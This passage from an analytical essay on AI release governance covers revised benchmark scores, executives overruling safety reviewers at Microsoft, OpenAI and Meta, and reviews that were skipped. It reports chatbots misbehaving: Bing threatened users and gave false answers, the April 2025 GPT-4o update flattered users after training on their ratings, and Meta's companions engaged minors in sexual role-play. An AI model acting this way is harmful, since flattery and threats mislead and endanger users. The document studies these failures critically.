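| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath (hardest problems) | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath (hardest problems) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

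OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the tools around the model and the run. It described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, also told Forlini that late changes were not unusual, because companies often adjust the test set-up in the last days before a launch.

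Because the hallucination rates were low, a drop of two to three percentage points greatly changed the ratio between them. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version (12.2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 2.9) and nearly five times Astra's in the republished version (9.4 ÷ 2 = 4.7). Both rates fell together and later returned to exactly their original values. This pattern suggests that OpenAI switched between two test set-ups or two ways of scoring, since random variation would be unlikely to produce it.

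The FrontierMath changes also made Astra look better for a time. Its score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. OpenAI usually takes competitors' scores from public leaderboards, so a change of source may explain the shifts.

Other changes worked against OpenAI. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test. These changes are evidence against the idea that OpenAI changed figures only to make Astra look better. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy still raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They found the hallucination result hard to check because the system card did not give the number of test questions.

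OpenAI had already decided to release Astra, so these changes did not affect that decision. Most of the scores also measure how useful a model is more than how dangerous it is. But outsiders use the same announcements and system cards to judge whether a release was reasonable, and they could trace these revisions only because an internet archive had saved the earlier pages.

Chen proposed that companies report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. This would take little work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most changes to its safety policy. OpenAI later explained that Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench came from a reasoning setting that its customers could not use. Readers would have known that from the start if OpenAI had put a dated note beside the score.

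## Releasing against the reviewers' findings

A company can leave its reviewers' assessment unchanged and still release the system. In that case, the decision-maker has considered something else more important than the reviewers' warning, such as a competitor, a launch date, encouraging figures from users, or a firm idea of what the product should be.

### A rival's lead: Microsoft's Bing chatbot

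Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They warned that it could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and undermine the facts a society relies on, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Communications Today. Some staff argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up. That summer, chief executive Satya Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI.

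OpenAI, which supplied the model, also warned Microsoft of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 that was not yet public, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI knew the model better than anyone, but an executive could have suspected its motives because it was about to compete with Bing. Some Microsoft employees already worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing.

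Microsoft announced the chatbot in February 2023. It gave users false and biased answers and threatened some of them, and Microsoft responded by limiting their chats. Nadella had been open about wanting to take search users from Google. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes him as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

The best-known argument for speed is an internal email that Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in March. He wrote that stopping to worry about problems the company could fix afterwards would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the lead is sometimes only a few weeks. The email came too late to influence the February release, but it is evidence of how at least one senior person thought about such decisions.

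Schillace's argument depends on two claims. One is that being first matters so much that a few weeks can decide the outcome. Bing was about six weeks ahead of Google's Bard, but ChatGPT had been public since November, so Microsoft could not have been first. By June 2023, Bing was still far less successful than ChatGPT. Some employees had also pointed out that Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT, which is a benefit of going second.

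The other claim is that the company can fix the problems later. This was partly true of the threats, which Microsoft could make rarer by shortening conversations. It is much less true of the harms in the 2022 documents, because even a quick change to the chatbot cannot retrieve disinformation that people have already read and passed on.

Microsoft denied that it had been careless. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft had connected the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate, built filters, and limited the first release. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued that nobody can perfect a product in a laboratory and that a company has to "get it out and test it with people". *Turmoil at OpenAI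 Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes this remark and argues instead that companies should keep products in the lab until they are fully tested and safe.

Mehdi is right that a company cannot find every fault before release, and this is a reason to start with few users. But it does not justify overriding a warning about a danger that staff have already identified.

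It is also unclear whether Nadella overruled anyone. The Times did not report that the ethics staff had formally advised against the release, or that Nadella had read their documents. Their warnings were broad, and a two-week delay would not have made a chatbot harmless to critical thinking. Even a warning that turns out to be correct is easy to set aside if it specifies no test or condition for release.

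In October 2022, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the daily Bing meetings, and after the release they wrote down further concerns, including that people might depend on the chatbot too much or believe it was human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March, so they were no longer there to check whether their predictions were coming true. Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics, and nobody has reported that the layoffs were a response to the warnings.

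### A date fixed before testing: GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the first big chance to use the company's new *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before safety testing began. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees.

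A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had held practice runs in the preceding weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

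The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence because it let the company respond to a bad result by releasing a different model instead of cancelling the event. It also weakens the party as evidence of recklessness, since OpenAI expected to release some version of GPT-4o whatever the result.

But the plan was better suited to a clearly bad result than to an unclear one. Suppose a biology test gives a puzzling score on the fifth day of a seven-day window. Without a fixed release date, the testers would investigate until they understood the score, but now they have two days to show that it is alarming enough to replace the product. If they can't, the release goes ahead. The deadline shifts the burden of proof from the people who say the model is safe to those who suspect it is not. The Safety Advisory Group also learned in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results.

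No executive is known to have rejected a finding about GPT-4o. Employees expected the model to pass its tests, and nobody has reported that it failed one. The criticism is that OpenAI's leaders limited what the reviewers could find, which can have the same effect as overruling them but leaves no written record of a disagreement.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness team member said his colleagues had concluded, "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days.

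### Favourable user figures: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

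A fuller account followed on 2 May. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company used at the time:

- Automated tests covered abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experts talked to the model to see how it behaved, which staff called "vibe checks".
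- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed it in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process.

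The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the new version. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test measured, among other things, whether users gave the model a thumbs up. Sycophancy would improve a model's results on that test, so good results could not have revealed the problem.

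Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious behaviour problem. Testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones. Users like 90% of the sound updates.

| Evidence | Bad updates | Sound updates | Chance that the update is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Testers are uneasy | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Testers are uneasy, but users like it, and users like only 30% of bad updates | 12 | 171 | 7% |
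| Testers are uneasy, but users like it, and users like 90% of bad updates | 36 | 171 | 17% |

A good A/B test can reasonably reassure an executive who thinks users would notice most bad updates, but it should not reassure her at all if users like flattery. If the release has a 17% chance of being bad, a delay to investigate is worthwhile when a bad release would do more than about six times as much damage as the delay, assuming the investigation would find the problem.

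Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. He describes the decision fairly, but makes the testers' warning sound clearer than it was. Even on the generous assumptions in the table, about five out of six uneasy reactions would be false alarms. A company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off would cancel many good ones. It would have been more reasonable to delay this one for a few days and ask the testers exactly what was bothering them.

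OpenAI then changed its rules. It said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, and committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

This is an improvement, because a tester who feels uneasy can now cite a rule. But OpenAI did not say how strong an impression must be to block a release, or who decides. If the same leaders make that judgement shortly before a launch, they could weigh the evidence the same way they did in April.

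### An executive's product aims: Meta's AI companions

Meta released AI companions, chatbots that can play characters and hold personal conversations, in early 2024. Some of its safety staff objected to the company building them for romantic and sexual interactions, and were especially worried about minors. Their messages became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, cited them in a lawsuit against Meta. Aaj TV republished a Reuters article on the filing as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). The headline is misleading because the state, not the court, made the claim.

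In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market romantic characters under 18 to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He feared sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the product and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

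The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The documents contain more mixed evidence about what chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted.

| Issue | Zuckerberg's reported position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' access to romantic characters under 18 | Block it | An unnamed employee's message, February 2024 |
| Sexually explicit conversations with minors | Block them for at least younger teenagers | The same message |
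| Limits on sexual topics in general | Be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier" conversations | Summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 |
| A parental control to turn the chatbots off | Reject it | Messages between two employees, March 2024 |

Zuckerberg apparently agreed with the safety staff on romantic characters under 18. Staff were most clearly overruled on the parental control. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for it but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision". The March messages also mention work on romantic chatbots that minors would be allowed to use.

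All of this evidence is second-hand, since the documents cited in the filing include no message or memo written by Zuckerberg. A manager who wants to end an argument may overstate what the chief executive has decided. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18.

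Stone's reply is fair on those two points but does not address the parental controls. If Zuckerberg did set those limits, Meta failed to enforce them. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and offered sexual role-play to users of all ages. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta said that the guidelines document was a mistake and that it was changing its policies.

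According to the meeting summary, his reason was "general principles of choice and non-censorship". This is a serious argument for letting adults discuss sex with a chatbot, but a much weaker one for letting children do so, since the law and their parents limit children's choices in many other ways. It also hardly supports refusing parents a control that would have given them more choice.

According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited Meta's internal tests of its chatbots. In the worst result, the chatbots broke content policies 67% of the time. This figure does not establish what executives knew when they approved the product.

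New Mexico won both stages of its case against Meta, most of which concerned Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the safety of its platforms and imposed a $375 million penalty. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The order lasts five years, and Meta said it would appeal.

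A section of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets rules for Meta's chatbots. Meta had presented evidence that teenagers often got around its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use the chatbots as intended. Biedscheid held that a company should expect such misuse. He ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor. The section doesn't address whether Zuckerberg overruled his staff.

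Meta has since settled with many other states. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), that settlement and a separate one with Texas would cost Meta up to about $18 billion and require changes to Facebook and Instagram. The larger settlement still needed a court's approval when it was announced in August, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

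Meta has also moved towards what its safety staff wanted. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready. In October, it let parents see the topics their children discuss with the Meta AI app, though not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Staff had pushed for parental controls more than two and a half years earlier.

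### Who should have the last word

These cases alone do not justify giving reviewers a veto, because they cannot establish how often executives are wrong to overrule them. Journalists and courts investigate releases that go badly. When an executive overrules a mistaken warning and releases a useful, harmless product, the decision rarely gets reported, and nobody knows how many such decisions there are.

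Defenders of executive control argue that the executive answers to the board, customers and courts if a release goes wrong, and that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for someone else's decision. They add that a reviewer with a veto could stop a valuable product and never have to explain the loss.

The weakness in this argument is that executives often answer for the result late, indirectly or not at all. New Mexico's judgment came about two and a half years after the companions' release, and it requires Meta, not Zuckerberg, to pay. The children and parents who bore the risk had no say in the decision. Holding an executive responsible also requires proof of who decided what, and in Meta's case the public evidence is other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg thought. The argument therefore supports executive control only where the company records the executive's decision and someone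 can act on that record.

A second argument is that reviewers look for harm, and somebody also has to consider the benefits. Biedscheid, for example, accepted that encryption on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, might pose some risk to teenagers, but left it alone because he found that its privacy benefits outweighed that risk. He also refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because they would interfere unreasonably with its business. A reviewer told only to reduce risks to children might have recommended changing both.

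This is a good reason not to treat every warning as final. But Biedscheid weighed benefits to the public, gave his reasons in writing and had no financial interest in the outcome. An executive may count a larger market share as a benefit, although users gain nothing from it and may bear all the risk. Executives can also misjudge the benefits to users. In April 2025, OpenAI treated users' enjoyment of a flattering model as a reason to release it.

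Defenders also argue that reviewers are too cautious. Managers may blame a reviewer for a harm she failed to predict, but hardly anyone will blame her for delaying a useful product by a month, so she has reason to ask for one more test. This is plausible, and judging by the numbers in the invented example, most vague warnings could be false alarms even when testers are good at their job. However, the executive's incentives usually favour release, so replacing a cautious person with an eager one does not remove the bias. It is better to ask the reviewer what result would change her mind, and then run a test that could produce it.

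All of these arguments assume that the executive knows what the reviewers found. If someone has deleted the reviewers' advice, as reportedly happened with Bard, or the reviewers have had only a week for their review, the executive may have the authority and responsibility to decide but not know enough to decide well.

There is also a practical argument for letting leaders overrule reviewers: reviewers can disagree among themselves, as OpenAI's testers apparently did, and someone has to end the discussion. OpenAI had this in mind when it allowed its leaders to decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. But a company can prevent endless delay by giving reviewers a deadline, without ignoring what they say before then.

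Giving reviewers a veto would create other problems. Executives who could not overrule a reviewer would have more reason to influence her before she wrote anything, or to appoint someone more agreeable. Reviewers might also soften their findings if they knew a severe rating would automatically stop a launch.

Who should be able to overrule the reviewers probably depends on the possible harm. If a mistake would be minor and the company could quickly reverse it, an executive can reasonably decide alone. If people could die, or if children would bear the risk, overruling the reviewers should require the agreement of someone with no stake in the launch date, such as an independent board member. The reviewers would not have an absolute veto, but an executive would have to convince at least one person who could refuse. This requirement would slow some good releases, and it would fail if that person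 depended on the executive for information, so the reviewers should be able to speak to that person directly.

### What a defensible overruling records

Suppose the reviewer in the medicines case still advises waiting two weeks, because the filter misses parents who write "my six-year-old". A pharmacists' strike will begin on Monday, and the executive thinks it will leave many people with nobody to ask about their medicines, so she decides to release the chatbot now. A defensible record of her decision might read as follows.

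| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the reviewer advise? | "Wait until the filter works. Too high a dose could put a child in hospital." |
| Does the executive dispute the finding or the rating? | No, she accepts both |
| Why release now? | The strike will leave people without advice for about two weeks |
| Who benefits, and who bears the risk? | Adults with questions about their own medicines benefit; children bear most of the risk |
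| What has changed to reduce the risk? | 2,000 invited users instead of everyone; no answers about doses for anyone but the user |
| What would prove the decision wrong? | One confirmed case of too high a dose for a child |
| What happens then? | The engineer on duty switches the chatbot off within an hour, without asking permission |
| Who agreed, and who knows? | An independent board member agreed; the reviewer has read this record |
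| When does the approval end? | After seven days, unless the executive renews it in writing |

An executive who overrules a reviewer should say whether she disputes the finding, because "we considered the concerns" could mean either of two things. She may think the danger is smaller than the reviewer says, in which case she should point to evidence. Or she may accept the danger and think the benefits justify it, in which case she should say what they are and who receives them.

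Asking in advance what would prove the decision wrong can also expose a weak argument for it. If OpenAI's leaders had asked this before the April 2025 update, they might have noticed that users' approval could not prove the worried testers wrong, because users would also approve of a model that flattered them.

Company lawyers may object that such a record would help people sue. If an executive writes that she accepts a risk to children and a child is then hurt, her statement becomes very damaging evidence. This is a real drawback, and it may lead companies to settle these questions in conversation. But Meta's employees wrote about the decisions anyway, and the state could cite their versions while Meta had no memo from Zuckerberg to offer in response. A written reason protects an executive who had a good one, and is most dangerous to an executive who would not want to defend her real reason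 in public.

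## Releasing without the required review

Skipping a required review leaves less evidence than overruling one. When an executive overrules a reviewer, the finding still exists, and someone can later ask why she rejected it. When the medicines team let its chatbot read photographs of prescriptions, it avoided review by calling the change a small update, and nobody had measured how often the chatbot misread a handwritten dose. If a misread dose later poisons a patient, the team can truthfully tell investigators that no reviewer objected.

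A bypass is also harder to notice at the time, because the reviewer may not know that the feature exists. A reviewer who is overruled knows what happened and can go to the board.

Some releases have to go ahead without a full review, because a large company changes its products too often for reviewers to study every change. It therefore matters who decides that a release is exempt, and whether a reviewer could find out in time to object.

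### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI built models that Microsoft put into its products, so either company could release something the other had not checked. In 2021 they set up a joint review, run by a Deployment Safety Board with members from both. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included the results of simulated attacks. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

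Microsoft's description of the board did not say what the thresholds were or whether a small trial counted as a first release, so outsiders cannot tell from the rules alone which releases needed a review. But the companies sent GPT-4 to the board, which suggests that both accepted that it needed one.

Three disputed episodes involve this board and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Episode | Main evidence |
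|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it | Sworn testimony and press reports; Microsoft has confirmed the test |
| Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Press reports based on insiders' accounts |
| Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted a model from review, which she says was untrue | Murati's sworn testimony |

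The testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a competing AI company, xAI. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used the testimony of former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's credibility. Their questions were therefore meant to draw out damaging testimony about him, though the witnesses answered under oath.

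### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot on Bing users in India, as Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. The chatbot used a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft ran the test before the safety board had evaluated the model.

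The New Yorker published a fuller account in April 2026, based on interviews and internal documents. It reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). If so, Microsoft ignored its partner's advice as well as bypassing the board. It is unclear whether anyone at Microsoft decided the review did not apply, perhaps because this was only a test, or whether the Bing team did not wait for it.

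Microsoft's public account of its tests in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" there in late 2020. Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that they had. The 2023 statement could still be literally true, since the tests may have begun with older models and switched to GPT-4 later. But a reviewer who relied on it would have had no reason to think that Microsoft had skipped a required review.

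OpenAI's directors found out by chance. As one of them, Tasha McCauley, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker article, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

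Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This could partly excuse Altman if he learned of the test late, but the report is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against the test. The New Yorker's wording implies that he knew by the time of the briefing.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (June 2023), Altman wrote that OpenAI tests each new version of its models before releasing it, and that it had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before making it publicly available. Both statements may be accurate, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, ran the India trial. But the trial apparently took place during those six months, and a senator could reasonably have assumed that no member of the public had used GPT-4 before they ended.

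Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk. She objected to the precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed before its models became more dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, agreed that "what matters is the process issue".

This is a good argument even though the trial seems to have done little harm. Staff who skip a review because they expect a low risk are relying on the judgement that the review is supposed to check. They may have been right about GPT-4, but a company that lets staff skip reviews for this reason will also let them do so when they are wrong about the risk.

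### Three enhancements and one approval

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

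OpenAI may not have released the other two enhancements without approval, in which case it did not bypass the review. But a false report of approval can have the same effect as a bypass, because directors who believe a review is finished have no reason to ask for it. A member of the safety board would have known that the report was false, but only after hearing what Altman had told the directors.

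The summary does not show that Altman knew his statement was wrong. He could have confused a feature that the safety board had discussed with one it had approved. In 2024, Toner said that Altman could always offer an explanation that sounded innocent for an incident, and that after years of this, the four directors who fired him in November 2023 no longer believed what he told them. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

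McCauley similarly told the court that the directors did not trust that the information they received allowed them "to make decisions in an informed way". According to TechCrunch, Altman had also failed to tell them about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

Asking for documents would have been a better check than judging Altman's sincerity. The safety board's process produced written records, so the directors could have asked to see an approval for each enhancement. Such a request would not harm an honest executive and would reveal any mistake he had made.

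### The exemption that Murati checked

In a recorded deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth.

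Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Some coverage of the trial confuses this episode with the India test, but OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after that test.

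Murati's evidence is stronger than the press reports about the enhancements because she took part in the conversation and testified under penalty of perjury. But it is one person's account, and she was relaying what Kwon had told her. She could not know whether Altman had lied or misunderstood a lawyer. She also runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

In the same testimony, she also criticised the directors' decision to fire Altman, saying it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time before answering "not always".

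Altman's lawyers complained in a brief that Musk's lawyer had confronted Altman with unsubstantiated claims, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, but that doesn't change what Altman told Murati in 2023.

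The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati.

A claimed legal exemption is hard to challenge because most engineers and safety staff do not feel qualified to argue with a lawyer, who may not be present. Murati checked this one in a single conversation, but she was one of the most senior people in the company. A junior reviewer might hesitate to ask the general counsel whether the chief executive had quoted him correctly. If Murati had not asked, the safety board might never have learned there was a model to review.

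### Google's fast track

A company can also reduce review openly by changing its rules. In January 2023, the New York Times described a Google presentation about releasing AI faster. Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. The company also planned to find ways for product teams to do their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

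Altman replied publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Microsoft had already tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India.

Reviewers still saw the products on the fast track, so it did not bypass review, but they had less time to find problems. Under self-review, there is no independent reviewer. This breaks no rule if senior managers have authorised it, but the product team judges its own work while it has a release date to meet. In the diving example, nobody outside the team would have seen or questioned its guess that only 10% of users would act on a dangerous answer.

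Self-review makes sense for small changes, since the team knows the product best and can check a change within hours. Reviewers could also inspect a sample of the self-reviews afterwards. But if the team alone decides which changes are small, reviewers learn that it misjudged one only from the sample or from an accident.

Google kept using separate reviewers, such as the two who advised against releasing Bard, and the number of reviews it reported more than doubled in 2023. However, a count of completed reviews does not show how many other products were checked only by their own teams.

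### Automated reviews at Meta

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews for changes to products such as Facebook and Instagram. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before its release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, and software would usually respond immediately with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

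Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. It also said it audits the automated decisions. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's approach could find more problems than reviewing everything by hand. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, and 50 of them have a serious problem. Reviewers who check every change are so rushed that they catch only 60% of the problems, or 30. If software sends them only the 100 changes it rates riskiest, they have ten times as long for each and catch 90% of the problems in those changes. They would then catch more than 30 problems if those 100 changes included at least 34 of the 50 with a serious problem.

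| | People review all 1,000 changes | Software picks 100 for people to review |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems that reach a reviewer | 50 | 40 |
| Share of those that reviewers spot | 60% | 90% |
| Serious problems found | 30 | 36 |

Automation does better here as long as the software sends reviewers more than two-thirds of the serious problems. But the advantage disappears if the company uses the time saved to employ fewer reviewers, because each is then as rushed as before.

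The software also depends on the product team's answers. A team that describes a companion chatbot as "a new way to message" may get an immediate approval without lying. In this example, ten of the 900 automatic approvals have serious problems that never reach a reviewer. An audit of a random 5% of the approvals would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten.

Meta's managers decided which kinds of change could skip human review, and the software applies that decision to each case. A reviewer can discover a mistake only if an audit includes the case or someone reports it. The audits are therefore an important part of Meta's defence, and their value depends on how many approvals Meta checks and whether it focuses on sensitive products.

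### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

A system card is only the public report of a review, so a missing card does not prove that the review was skipped. OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly without publishing the results. Customers and outside researchers, unlike OpenAI's own staff, could not have known which tests the company had run.

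According to CyberScoop, OpenAI cited its newly revised safety framework, which focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and risks that no existing Safeguards Report covers. OpenAI also cited a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

The framework gives OpenAI a reasonable defence on catastrophic risks. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the more capable o3, which its reviewers had judged below High in every category. If o3 could not give a novice dangerous help with biology, GPT-4.1 probably could not either.

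But a less capable model can still behave worse. Less than a month after the framework came out, security researchers were raising concerns about GPT-4.1. Eleven days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a problem unrelated to how capable the model was. System cards often cover such behaviour as well as dangerous capabilities.

The 2023 test also exempts more capable models as the industry advances. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it was more capable than GPT-4, which had come with one two years earlier. A company can skip the card for a model that would have needed one when the best models were weaker, even though the model could do no less harm now.

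OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a system card. It could have published a one-page note with its reason, the tests it had run and the main results. This would have taken far less work than a system card, and outside researchers could have checked whether the exemption was justified.

### Letting reviewers see what is exempt

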